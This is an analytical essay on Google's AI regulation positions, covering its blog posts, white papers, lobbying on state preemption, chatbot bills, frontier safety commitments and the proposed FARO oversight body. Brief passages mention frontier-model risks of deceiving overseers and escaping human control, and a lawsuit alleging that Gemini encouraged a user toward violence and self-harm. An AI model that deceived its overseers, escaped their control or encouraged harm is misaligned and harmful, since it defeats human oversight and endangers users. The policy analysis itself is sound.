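# Google's public policy blog and the company's positions on AI regulation

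## What does Google publish on AI policy, and what did it first ask for?

Google, Alphabet's search, cloud and AI company, publishes its views on AI law in two main places. One is the Public Policy section of its blog, The Keyword, at blog.google. The section's index page, *Public Policy*, describes its contents as "Updates on technology policy issues". The other is a companion site, publicpolicy.google, which holds papers, event reports and lists of bills that Google supports. Google's policy posts also cover its other dealings with governments. For example, the author page *Kent Walker* lists a post attacking a US Justice Department antitrust proposal alongside posts on AI regulation.

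Kent Walker, President of Global Affairs at Google and Alphabet, writes most of the general statements. Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations notes that Walker also oversees the company's legal, regulatory and compliance work. Anne Wall, who heads US federal government affairs, writes about bills before Congress, and Karen Massin writes about the European Union. Google formed Wall's team in 2024 to handle the administration, Congress and think tanks together, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site.

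Most of the posts are short and link to something longer: a white paper, or an official filing such as the comments that Google sent the White House in March 2025. Others report a speech or endorse a bill. The posts are good evidence of what Google was willing to say in public on a given date, but weak evidence of what its lobbyists ask for when a committee is redrafting a clause, and no evidence that the company follows its own advice. Posts that endorse a numbered bill are more specific than most, because anyone can look the bill up. Support for "proportionate, risk-based" rules commits Google to very little until somebody writes down which uses are risky. Zakrzewski (2020) was an early sceptic, writing in *The Technology 202*, a Washington Post newsletter, that technology executives had begun to embrace regulation, "As long as the rules are written on their terms."

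### "Too important not to regulate"

In January 2020, Sundar Pichai, who had just become Alphabet's chief executive, wrote in the Financial Times that AI needed regulation: "It is too important not to." 9to5Google quoted the passage in *Alphabet and Google CEO Sundar Pichai calls for AI regulation* (2020). It became the first half of Google's standard sentence on the subject. In an undated paper, *Recommendations for Regulating AI*, Google credited Pichai with the passage and added that the challenge was to regulate proportionately while enabling innovation.

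The short version of Google's position, that AI is "too important not to regulate, and too important not to regulate well", dates from the spring of 2023. Pichai used both halves at the end of March, in response to an open letter that called on AI labs to pause for six months and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. Fortune (2023) reported that he agreed about regulation but not about a moratorium. Walker used the sentence that same spring in Google's *A shared agenda for responsible AI progress*, introducing it with "As we've said for years". Google had been saying the first half for years. Pichai repeated the sentence in the Financial Times in May, according to another Fortune (2023) report. Walker later used it in a speech in Brussels, which The Washington Times covered while the EU's AI rules faced what the newspaper called a "do-or-die moment".

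Google used the sentence in March 2023, when the alternative was a moratorium, and in Brussels, when it was a statute close to completion. Each time, the first half placed Google among the supporters of regulation, and the second half left it free to object to the regulation at hand. Readers have to go to the longer papers to learn whether Google would back a given bill, because the sentence alone doesn't show it.

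### The agenda of May 2023

On 19 May 2023, *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress* (Walker, 2023) presented a Google white paper of recommendations for governments. The white paper, *A Policy Agenda for Responsible Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, has three parts: opportunity, responsibility and security.

Under opportunity, Google asked governments to fund basic research, offer prizes for solving hard problems, share computing power with academics and small firms, ease visas for AI specialists and retrain workers whose jobs AI displaced. It also asked for a safe harbour in competition law so that rival companies could collaborate on safety research.

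The responsibility part comes closest to ordinary regulation. Google wanted existing agencies to explain how current law applied to AI, and it accepted new duties for "high-risk AI systems". Companies would have to document a system's intended uses and known risks, put it through an expert risk assessment, and disclose the results, with protection for trade secrets. Regulators could penalise companies that failed to comply, after giving them a reasonable chance to fix the problem. These are real obligations, but two details soften them. The experts could be "internal", meaning the company's own staff, provided they were independent. And Google defined high risk by intended use, as "applications that pose a material risk of significantly harming people or property" or that imperil access to essential services. This definition excludes a general-purpose model, however capable, that is released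 with no particular application in mind.

The security part dealt mostly with trade controls, disinformation and sharing information about vulnerabilities. Near its end, Google suggested that governments "Consider thresholds (e.g., size, capability)" beyond which AI systems might need additional oversight. Such a threshold would apply to a model because of what it can do, before anyone has chosen a use for it. The same reasoning underlies later laws on frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. Some of these laws define frontier models by the computation used in training, and a common figure is 10^26 operations. In *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), Google says it would use that figure only as a stopgap.

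Google rejected the pause in a single sentence that appears in both the post and the paper, writing that calls for a halt were "unlikely to be successful or effective" and risked forgoing AI's benefits and falling behind those who embraced it. Google may well have been right that a pause would not hold, but neither argument addresses the letter's main concern, that developers could not understand or reliably control what they were building. The risk of falling behind also exists only if others keep going, a problem the letter's signatories wanted governments to step in to solve.

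To promote cooperation, Google proposed a Global Forum on AI, modeled on the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, through which internet companies coordinate against terrorist use of their services. The new forum would develop common practices for red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults), bounties for people who report bugs or bias, and watermarks for AI-generated material. The post and the paper differ on who would belong. Walker wrote that "leading companies could come together" to form it, while the white paper describes a "multistakeholder partnership". The difference matters because a forum of companies would be writing standards for its own members. Neither version would have given the forum the power to stop a release.

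### The opportunity agendas and the workforce bills

Six months later Google expanded the first of the three parts into a separate programme. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety at the end of October 2023, and the G7 had just issued a code of conduct for developers. In *An opportunity agenda for AI*, published on 14 November, Walker (2023) welcomed both and argued that it was "time to widen the aperture". Google uses "opportunity agenda" to mean a policy paper that asks governments to invest in AI, train workers and speed adoption.

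Google's *The AI Opportunity Agenda* asked governments to set up a Global Resource for AI Research, which would give academics and small companies in poorer countries access to computing power, data and software. It called for a global AI Corps to train workers on the job, and an "AI adjustment assistance program" for people whose work AI disrupts. Google conceded that earlier such schemes, including trade adjustment assistance, had not done enough to prepare displaced workers for new occupations. It also proposed cheap loans and "digital coaches" for small businesses, and fellowships to bring private-sector specialists into government.

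Some of these recommendations would be useful whoever proposed them, though some would also help Google's sales. The paper recommends that governments adopt "cloud-first standards" in procurement, and Google sells cloud computing. Under the heading "Enabling Regulation", it also recommends that rules govern specific applications of AI, require no more of AI than of the processes it replaces, and let businesses prove compliance by meeting a common technical standard.

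Walker extended the theme to Europe in December 2023 with a post entitled "Seizing the AI opportunity in Europe". Google's *An AI Opportunity Agenda for the United States* turned the global proposals into national ones. The AI Corps became an American AI Corps. The agenda also proposed that community colleges and AI developers run "AI workforce clinics", modelled on existing cybersecurity clinics, to give students practical experience. It called on Congress to pass the CREATE AI Act, which would give a legal basis to the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing and data for researchers. Google's charitable arm committed $75 million for training, aiming to reach more than a million Americans.

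By 2026 the workforce chapter had become a list of bills that Google supported. On 6 April Google endorsed a set of bipartisan bills in Congress. PPC Land counted 14, although the lists in its article add up to 15. *Google Supports Bipartisan Bills to Prepare U.S. Workforce for AI Transition* (Wall, 2026) groups them by purpose: measuring AI's effect on the economy, teaching AI skills, and encouraging employers to adopt AI in ways that help workers. Wall added eight more on 11 June, and the list now has 24. "Bipartisan" doesn't clearly fit every bill, since the only sponsors Wall names for the Workforce of the Future Act and the AI Literacy and Inclusion Act are Democrats.

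The AI Workforce Training Act would give businesses a tax credit worth 30% of what they spend on AI training for their employees. The NSF AI Education Act of 2025 would pay for scholarships, fellowships and teacher training through the National Science Foundation. The House Science Committee voted 33 to 0 to send it to the full House. A later addition to the list, the Workforce Transparency Act, would have the Labor Department collect and publish data on how people use AI at work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft also endorsed it, according to Nextgov's *Tech bills of the week* (2026).

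The companies' agreement is easy to understand because the bills would require little of them. The Workforce Transparency Act comes closest to imposing a requirement on AI developers, but they would provide the data voluntarily. The other two would spend public money or forgo tax revenue. That doesn't make them bad bills, and the need for better employment data is hard to dispute. But support for them is weak evidence of how Google would respond to a law that restricted what it could build or release.

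### Seven principles and five bills

Google had tried to be more specific about regulation itself two years before, when states from Connecticut to California were drafting AI laws. On 26 June 2024 Walker (2024), in *7 principles for getting AI regulation right*, asked what regulating "well" meant in practice and answered with seven principles:

1. Support responsible innovation, by funding research and safeguards together.
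2. Focus on outputs, and leave the computer science alone.
3. Strike a balance on copyright, with a machine-readable way for websites to opt out of AI training.
4. Plug gaps in existing laws without duplicating them.
5. Empower existing agencies.
6. Adopt a hub-and-spoke model, with technical expertise at the centre and regulation in each sector.
7. Strive for alignment between jurisdictions.

Under the last of these, Walker counted more than 600 state AI bills and called for "truly national approaches". The legal means of producing one is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Walker did not ask for it by name in this post.

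The fourth principle rests on a slogan that Google still uses: if something is illegal without AI, it is illegal with AI. This is sound for fraud or discrimination, and it is a fair reason not to duplicate existing laws. It is less helpful as a guide to new legislation, because Walker did not identify any gap that Congress should fill.

The five bills that Walker endorsed alongside the principles came from a May 2024 Senate policy roadmap by majority leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues from both parties. The roadmap's recommendations include spending at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI research and passing the CREATE AI Act, according to Indiana University's *Federal Update* (2024). PYMNTS's *AI Regulation* names two of the five bills, the Future of AI Innovation Act and the AI Grand Challenges Act. The first would have the US AI Safety Institute write voluntary guidelines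 and standards and set up places to test AI at the national laboratories (Culhane, 2024, *BSA Offers Perspectives on Senate AI*). The second would create a prize programme for AI research (Axios, 2024).

So the post about regulation supported bills for prizes and voluntary standards. That support did not guarantee that they would pass. A Senate committee took up a batch of AI bills just before the August recess, and the law firm DLA Piper (2024) warned that very little time remained to pass them on the floor. The CREATE AI Act, which Google backed in its American opportunity agenda, was still pending in July 2026, when a commentary in Fortune (2026) urged senators to move it ahead of the 300 or more other AI bills of that Congress.

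### Engines, electricity and rules on the model

The second, fifth and sixth principles together describe who should regulate what. Google wants regulators to act on what an AI system produces in use (its "outputs"), such as a loan decision or a diagnosis, rather than on what goes into making it (its "inputs"), such as the training method and the computing power. Under the hub-and-spoke model, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and standards, would be the hub. It would supply expertise to the banking, drug and transport regulators, which would apply it to their own industries.

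This leaves no place for a single AI regulator. In 2023, Walker told an audience that the country needed "every agency to be an AI agency" more than it needed a new agency, according to The Hill's *Google global affairs chief says global alignment on AI ‘going surprisingly well’* (2023). The 2024 post supports the point by noting that there is no Department of Engines and that no single law covers all uses of electricity.

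The analogy works well for many uses. In *Recommendations for Regulating AI*, Google pointed out that police officers might use facial recognition to confirm a colleague's identity or to watch a crowd. The risks are very different, so a rule on the technology would be too strict for the first use or too lax for the second. A health regulator also knows more about medical devices than a new AI agency would. Google, itself a very large supplier of multipurpose systems, also concluded that the organisation deploying an AI application should assess its risks, because the supplier of a multipurpose system cannot verify what customers do with it.

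Two weeks after the principles appeared, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, replied with its *Statement on Google's AI Principles* (2024). The group agreed that the Federal Aviation Administration may as well regulate AI-controlled aircraft, but it objected to the sectoral approach for models that do not belong to any one sector. If the same model can act as a therapist, a pharmacist and an investment adviser, some 20 agencies would have to examine it, each with a fraction of the necessary expertise, and the developer would face 20 sets of rules. For general-purpose models, the sectoral approach could therefore be the heavier burden, although Google usually presents it as the lighter one.

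The Center for AI Policy also objected that a regulator that waited for a harmful output would act only after the harm was done. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, produces nothing dangerous, but the group argued that the same deep learning principles could help someone identify a new poison or virus. It therefore wanted safety requirements and outside auditors during training, at least for runs that use $100 million worth of computing power. The group liked the idea of a hub but didn't want NIST at the center, because NIST's standards are voluntary.

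The objection about timing seems the stronger of the two, and it exposes a weakness in Google's argument about responsibility. A person who uses a model to design a pathogen has no dedicated regulator, as a bank or hospital does, so the developer, before release, is the last party able to test the model for that ability and act on the result. The developer can find out whether its model gives expert help with biological weapons without foreseeing every use. A dollar figure is a poor measure of danger, though, and a rule based on one will cover some harmless models and miss some hazardous ones.

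The comparison with engines and electricity does not fully support Google's case. The United States has no Department of Engines, but the Environmental Protection Agency certifies car engines for emissions before manufacturers may sell them, and the Federal Aviation Administration certifies the design of aircraft engines. These rules apply to the machine itself, before it has harmed anyone. The comparison is a good argument against having one regulator for everything, but not against regulating the technology itself.

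Google narrowed its claim in its June 2026 white paper, applying "outputs, not inputs" only to what it calls widely deployed AI, meaning everyday applications such as chatbots that run on models below the frontier. For frontier models, it proposed a separate regulatory organization and cited precedents including the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes binding rules for the electricity grid.

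## Does Google want federal law to replace state AI laws?

Google wants federal law to replace state laws on frontier models, and has said so in writing since March 2025. Its position on other kinds of AI law is less clear. Google has supported several state bills on chatbots, but a trade group it belongs to lobbied Congress for a ten-year ban on all state regulation of AI.

### California's SB 1047

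When Walker called for "truly national approaches" in June 2024, California's legislature was considering the most disputed state AI bill of the year. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced SB 1047 that February. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and exceeded a computing threshold adapted from President Biden's executive order. Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, describes what the final version required of their developers. They would have to:

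- assess before release whether a model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty event or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and put safeguards in place
- take reasonable care to avoid such harm, and follow a written safety protocol that they published in redacted form
- keep the ability to shut down any model under their control
- hire an outside auditor every year and send the state attorney general a statement of compliance
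- report safety incidents

The attorney general could sue for damages or a court order, and in limited cases for civil penalties.

Google told lawmakers that SB 1047 would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Kohler lists Google with Meta and OpenAI among the developers who objected that the bill regulated how companies build models rather than the harm people do with them, which is an application of Google's "outputs" principle.

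The prediction about California's economy is hard to test because SB 1047 never took effect. In response to it, Wiener told an audience of startup founders that opponents of the state's 2018 privacy law had also said everyone would leave, and that this hadn't happened. The comparison is limited because the bill would have exposed developers to lawsuits over catastrophes.

Google said much less about whistleblowers. SB 1047 would have protected employees who told the attorney general or the labour commissioner about a model capable of critical harm. Current and former employees of Google and OpenAI had called for stronger protection that June. The Markup found little about whistleblowers in the long letters that Google, Meta and Microsoft sent to lawmakers, and Google declined to comment on the subject.

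Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 at the end of September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, an argument close to Google's. Yet Google's June 2026 white paper includes several of the bill's duties, such as a published safety framework and a yearly outside audit. Google would have a federally supervised body oversee them instead of a state attorney general. That suggests Google's objection to the bill was partly about who makes the rules, although models also became far more capable in those two years, and Google may have changed its mind.

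### What Google asked of the White House

In its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology*, dated 13 March 2025, Google asked the US administration to support "federal preemption of state-level laws that affect frontier AI models", calling this "properly a federal prerogative". It also wanted a national approach to privacy. Google was responding to a White House request for ideas for an AI Action Plan, which drew more than 8,700 submissions, according to TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan*.

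This appears to leave in place state laws on subjects such as election deepfakes, but "affect" is broad enough to cover a law on chatbots if the chatbot runs on a frontier model.

Google was vaguer about what would replace the state laws. It wanted a "unified national framework", but most of the federal measures it described for frontier models were voluntary ones, such as technical evaluations, security guidelines and safety benchmarks. If Congress had adopted the filing's proposals as written, states would have lost the power to regulate frontier models, and developers would have taken on no clear federal duty.

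The filing also covers liability if a government imposes obligations on high-risk systems. Google proposed that whoever has the most control over a step in an AI system's life should be responsible for that step. A developer trains the model, a deployer such as a hospital builds it into a service, and an end user types the requests. Google repeated its earlier argument that developers can see little of how others use their models. It proposed that deployers be responsible for the risks of use, with developers providing documentation to help them. It added, "Nor should developers bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users."

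The exemption does not follow from the principle about control. Suppose a developer releases a model with weak safeguards, and a user gets it to explain how to make a nerve agent. The developer controlled the safeguards, so it bears some of the responsibility under the principle, but the exemption would clear it because the user misused the model. American product liability law is generally stricter, since a manufacturer may be liable for misuse it could have foreseen. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 1047, told The Markup that "liability is alien to tech" and that this was what worried the companies about the bill.

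Google favoured disclosure through model cards (short documents that describe a model and its limits) and technical reports, which it said were already an industry norm. It asked the government to oppose any mandate that would expose trade secrets, let competitors copy a product or show attackers how to get round its protections. These exceptions are reasonable, and legislators can write them into law, as California's did by letting developers redact their safety protocols. But Google did not name any information about a frontier model that its developer should have to disclose to the public.

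In its post about the filing on The Keyword, Google repeated the request to preempt "a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development" but left out the parts about liability and disclosure.

### One rule, fifty rules or none

The practical argument for a national rule is that a developer trains one model and sells it everywhere. If states set different rules for testing or reporting, the developer must either meet all of them or follow the strictest, which in effect lets one state's legislators make policy for the country. Alla Valente, an analyst at Forrester Research, told TechTarget that companies could face "50 sets of AI regulations that all look vastly different".

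Google's 2026 white paper also argues that the federal government is better equipped than the states to regulate AI because it has access to intelligence they lack, which may be needed to judge whether a model gives real help with a biological weapon. OpenAI made a similar argument about California's SB 1047 in 2024. The argument about intelligence seems better than the one about fifty different state rulebooks, because few states have legislated on frontier models, and those that do can copy each other. For example, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had the state's RAISE Act amended to bring it closer to California's later law, SB 53.

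States respond that Congress has passed nothing to replace their laws. More than a dozen states have enacted comprehensive privacy laws since 2018, as Kohler notes, but Congress has not. Wiener told the startup founders that it was time to act "because I don't have any confidence the federal government is going to act". He also said he would welcome strong federal legislation that preempted SB 1047. So Wiener and Google largely agreed that the federal government should ideally regulate frontier models, but they disagreed about what should happen until it did. Preemption without a federal standard would settle that question in the companies' favour.

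### The moratorium and the executive order

Congress came close to preempting state AI laws in 2025. In May the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill with a provision barring states from regulating AI for ten years. The provision went well beyond what Google had requested in its filing, which was preemption on frontier models and some kind of federal framework.

The evidence that Google backed the moratorium comes from reporting about lobbyists, not from Google's own publications. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*, which summarises a Financial Times report, described an effort "by the likes of Amazon and Google". It named one lobbyist, Chip Pickering of the trade association INCOMPAS, who had pressed for the provision on behalf of members that include Google. Google did not reply to a request for comment for Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble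 to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Obsolete also reported that, in their submissions to the White House, Amazon had complained about a patchwork of state laws without explicitly asking for preemption, and Microsoft and Anthropic had not mentioned preemption. Google had therefore asked for more than some of its rivals before the moratorium came up.

Senator Ted Cruz, who led the provision, tried to save it by agreeing a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn that cut the ban to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and the use of a person's likeness. According to TIME's *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation*, 140 advocacy organisations replied that the new version would still shield technology companies from the laws Blackburn wanted to protect. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, according to Bloomberg Government's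 *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

Seven weeks later, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported that Google, OpenAI and Meta were again pressing the White House and Congress, after five states had passed significant AI laws.

The White House could offer only part of what they wanted, because overriding a state law takes an act of Congress, not an executive order. In an executive order signed on 11 December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. He threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws on that list. He also told White House advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress that would spare state laws on child safety. State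 AI laws stayed in force in the meantime.

In 2026 the administration followed with a nonbinding National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. When Google published its white paper in June, Congress had still not passed a general AI law to replace state laws.

Google's wording had softened by then. Preemption had just lost a vote 99 to 1, and the June paper does not use the word. Google wrote that the federal government "should ultimately be the lead jurisdiction" on matters of national security. In principle, states can keep their laws under a lead jurisdiction. But Google also asked for a "unified framework" for frontier safety, which would be hard to keep unified if California could add to it, so the paper probably still implies preemption for frontier models.

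### Which state laws has Google supported?

In the same paper, Google said it had "supported U.S. state legislation requiring frontier AI frameworks", along with transparency and incident reporting. It did not name that legislation, though it does name the workforce bills it endorses.

The most likely candidate is California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Wiener wrote it as a successor to SB 1047, and it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 cover the same subject. "Supported" could mean that Google endorsed one of these bills when its passage was in doubt, or that it stopped objecting after legislators amended it, which would be very different evidence of what Google is willing to accept.

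A California Assembly committee analysis lists changes that weakened SB 53 as it moved through the legislature. The maximum civil penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, and contractors lost their whistleblower protection. Developers would send a state office confidential summaries of their risk assessments for internally used models instead of publishing them. The bill also came to preempt local rules on frontier models, much as Google wants Congress to preempt California's rules.

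The analysis describes the bill's supporters as a coalition of civil society, labour and AI safety groups, plus one frontier developer, Anthropic. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google, opposed it. This doesn't establish Google's own view, since members sometimes disagree with their trade groups, but it does mean Google was helping to fund an opponent of the best-known state law that fits Google's description. Google could clear this up by publishing which bills it backed and when.

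### Chatbot bills

The evidence on chatbots is better. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states early in the year. Lawsuits added to the pressure. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) describes one in which a father alleges that Google's Gemini encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and later to take his own life. In its 2025 filing, Google argued that a developer has little sight of how others use its model. That argument would not help it much in a case like this, because Google both develops Gemini and offers it to the public.

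In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examined bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho that closely resemble a law Oregon had just passed. The bills would typically require a chatbot to remind users that it is not human, require its operator to prevent outputs that prompt suicidal thoughts, and add rules for minors, such as a ban on sexual content. They differ from Oregon's law in three ways, all of which help the companies.

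Every bill except Georgia's exempts chatbots built into another service. Transformer noted that this could let companies such as Google and Meta avoid the rules. The standalone Gemini app would presumably still be covered, but an assistant inside a search engine or email service might not be, even if a child used both in the same way.

The bills also restrict who can sue. Under the strictest versions, only the state attorney general can enforce the law, so a family whose child was harmed could not bring a claim under it. Industry groups say private suits encourage frivolous litigation. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, replied that attorneys general often lack the staff and money to enforce such laws.

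The remaining difference is what a company must know about a user's age. Hawaii's bill applies the child-safety disclosure rules only where the company has "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. Arizona's bill protects "an account holder who is a minor". If a 13-year-old opened a chatbot without logging in and asked for help with eighth-grade homework, Arizona's extra rules would not apply, because there is no account. Whether Hawaii's rules applied would depend on whether a mention of eighth grade amounts to reasonable certainty, and a parent asking for help with the same homework would look much the same to the company.

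Jaisimha calls this a "technical loophole". The Chamber of Progress raises the opposite objection, that even Hawaii's test could push companies to verify ages or collect more data about everyone. Both objections have merit, because companies that must protect every child have to find out which users are children, and exempting companies that don't know gives them a reason not to check. A legislature could avoid much of the problem by applying the basic protections to all users, though this would have some drawbacks for adults.

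Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii on 18 March. By then Hawaii's and Arizona's bills had each passed one chamber, while Nebraska's looked likely to die in committee. Transformer concluded that the similar wording of the exemptions suggested some form of coordination. The bills' resemblance to Oregon's law is weak evidence of this, because legislators often copy from other states. Copying is a less likely explanation for the similar exemptions that Oregon's law lacks, though these do not show who wrote them. Google did not respond to questions about the exemptions or its part in shaping the bills. Koustubh Bagchi, a vice president at the Chamber of Progress, had not seen any model bill but said that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when it worked with lawmakers on individual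 provisions.

The Chamber has also fought stricter proposals. Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* reported that the trade group argued the definition in AB 1064, a California bill on children's use of companion chatbots, would cover almost any AI tool. Google may or may not have shared that view.

### What Google asks Congress to do for children

Google's requests to Congress are more demanding than its general language about regulation would suggest. In the June 2026 paper, Google asked for federal rules that would require AI platforms to take reasonable measures to:

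- display persistent disclaimers and keep chatbots from claiming to be people
- filter out sexually explicit or romantic content
- avoid promoting emotional dependency

It also wanted a ban on unpredictable rewards and game-like features that encourage unhealthy use by children. When a user raises suicide or self-harm, the chatbot would have to pause the query and show crisis resources. Several of these rules govern product design, so for children Google accepts stricter regulation than penalties after a harmful output.

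Some members of Congress would go further. In May 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee advanced the GUARD Act, which would bar companies from offering AI chatbots to children and require them to verify users' ages, according to *Protecting Kids from GenAI* (2026), an article by the American law firm Boies Schiller Flexner. Google would let children use chatbots, with protections and parental control. There is a reasonable case for Google's approach, since a ban would also keep children from tutoring software that may help them, and would require adults to prove their age.

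Boies Schiller Flexner reports that legislators were also debating whether another federal bill, the KIDS Act, should override state privacy and child-protection laws. People in the states disagreed about whether chatbots inside other services should be exempt, whether families should be able to sue, and how sure a company must be that a user is a child. Google does not answer these questions in its paper. If Congress enacted Google's list and overrode the state laws, the federal answers would apply everywhere, including in states that had chosen stricter ones.

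## How does Google want the most capable AI models to be regulated?

Google wants a private organisation, funded by AI companies and supervised by a federal agency, to set safety standards for frontier models and check that developers meet them. Google proposed this in June 2026. Before then, most of what it had offered governments on its most capable models was voluntary.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

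In July 2023, Google and six other companies made commitments to the White House about AI models more powerful than any then available. Google promised to have its own staff and outside experts test such models for dangerous abilities. It also promised to protect their weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because a thief who has them can run a copy. For every significant new model, it would publish a report that covered the safety tests. The commitments set no deadline for these reports and no penalty for omitting one.

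Google and 15 other companies went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to publish a safety framework defining the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides for itself whether a model has reached them.

Google DeepMind had published its own rules, the Frontier Safety Framework, a few days before the summit. They define "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could do severe harm unless its developer takes extra precautions. The first version covered autonomy, biology, cyberattacks and AI research. Google DeepMind aimed to test its models each time the effective computing power behind them grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress (further training of an existing model), to have some warning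 before a model reached a critical level. It would then tighten security around the weights, limit what users could do with the model, or both.

Version 2, from February 2025, recommended a level of security for each capability and added the risk that a model might deceive the people overseeing it. In September, version 3 added the risk of harmful manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour, and extended safety reviews to some large-scale uses of models inside the company. Google's June 2026 white paper links to version 3.1.

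Google can change the framework at any time. Version 2 also warned that Google's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This is partly reasonable, because strong security at one company does little good if an equally dangerous model can be stolen from another. But it also means that a careless competitor could give Google a reason to relax its own protections, which is a good argument for a common rule that no developer can drop.

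### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had promised to publish safety reports, but on 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card. Within days it offered the model to free users of the Gemini app. Google said that the release was "experimental", that it had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. It published a short model card in mid-April and more detail at the end of the month.

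In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had examined its models.

Neither set of commitments gave a date for publication, which supports Google's case. The label "experimental" is a weaker defense, because it did not change the risk once anyone could use the model for free, and people need the report at the time of a release to judge whether it is safe. Google did better with Gemini 3 Pro that November, publishing a model card and a separate report on the Frontier Safety Framework tests in the same month as the release.

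### The organisation Google proposed

In its white paper of 25 June 2026, Google divided AI policy into two tracks. Widely deployed AI would stay under existing laws, which Congress would amend where necessary. A new frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO, would oversee frontier models. Google had opposed a single AI regulator in 2024. A FARO would be similar, but would cover only the most advanced models.

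AI companies would pay for the FARO. Google argues that this would let the FARO hire specialists at market salaries, which government agencies struggle to match. Some of the staff would hold security clearances. The board would include independent directors and industry representatives, but Google does not specify which group would have the majority. Google suggests that the Commerce Department, the Treasury or the Department of Energy oversee the FARO.

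A company would become a member once it had developed a frontier model, which at first could mean a model trained with 10^26 operations. The FARO or NIST would then replace this figure with a test of whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Walker, 2026), an interview for a podcast by the legal publication Lawfare, Walker explained that a computing threshold will not cover some dangerous models because smaller models are becoming more capable.

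The proposed test does not mention deception or escape from human control, although Google DeepMind's own framework has covered deception since 2025. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because a model that could break out of its developer's systems would probably also be good at cyberattacks.

### One model, from framework to release

Under Google's plan, a company that wants to release a model trained with more than the threshold amount of computation would already have published a safety framework. The framework would set out levels of risk and the precautions for each, and explain how the company protects unreleased model weights, responds to serious incidents and supervises its own staff.

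Once a year, a professional audit firm would check whether the company had followed that framework. Google calls this a "procedural" audit. It does not involve testing the model. If the audit took place every January, the auditor might not look at the work on a model released in October until three months later. A less demanding framework would also make the audit easier to pass.

Before the release, the company would attest to the FARO that it had followed its framework and applied appropriate standards for testing and reducing risk. Google writes that the FARO could "verify" safety practices before a launch, but does not explain what would happen if the FARO disagreed with the attestation. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) compare five companies' proposals in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* and interpret this step as self-certification, with no discretionary government power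 to block a release. Anthropic wants a new agency that could block a release, while Meta rejects any review before release.

If the model advanced the state of the art in a field that matters to national security, the company would also notify the federal government and give it early access. Google refers here to an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. The order encourages developers to provide access 30 days before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). It does not compel them to share anything, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

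Google attaches three conditions to the audits:

- Auditors would work from a standard set of documents chosen in advance, such as model cards.
- Companies could respond to the findings and submit a plan for fixing problems before the auditor finished the report.
- The final report would go to the FARO in confidence.

Each has a reasonable purpose. Standard documents make companies easier to compare, and a published list of security weaknesses would help attackers. But together they would limit what anyone learned. Model cards are usually public already, so an auditor who saw little else would know little more than a diligent journalist. Auditors normally let a company respond to their findings, but the FARO should also receive the original findings, because a problem the company promised to fix may have affected a model already on sale.

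Once the FARO had settled on technical standards, developers "could be required" to submit the models themselves to independent auditors. This would be a much more serious check, and Google gives no date for it.

*Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), the short blog post that introduced the paper, calls the audits "voluntary". The paper does not use that word for them, and it is unclear about whether they would be compulsory. It says developers "could" hire auditors, which sounds optional, but also that the FARO would ensure that companies took part in annual audits. Google describes its models for the FARO as bodies that enforce binding rules. As published, the plan could lead both a legislator and a reluctant developer to believe that Google supported their position. Perhaps Google means that audits would start as voluntary and become compulsory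 later.

### What stockbrokers and power companies show

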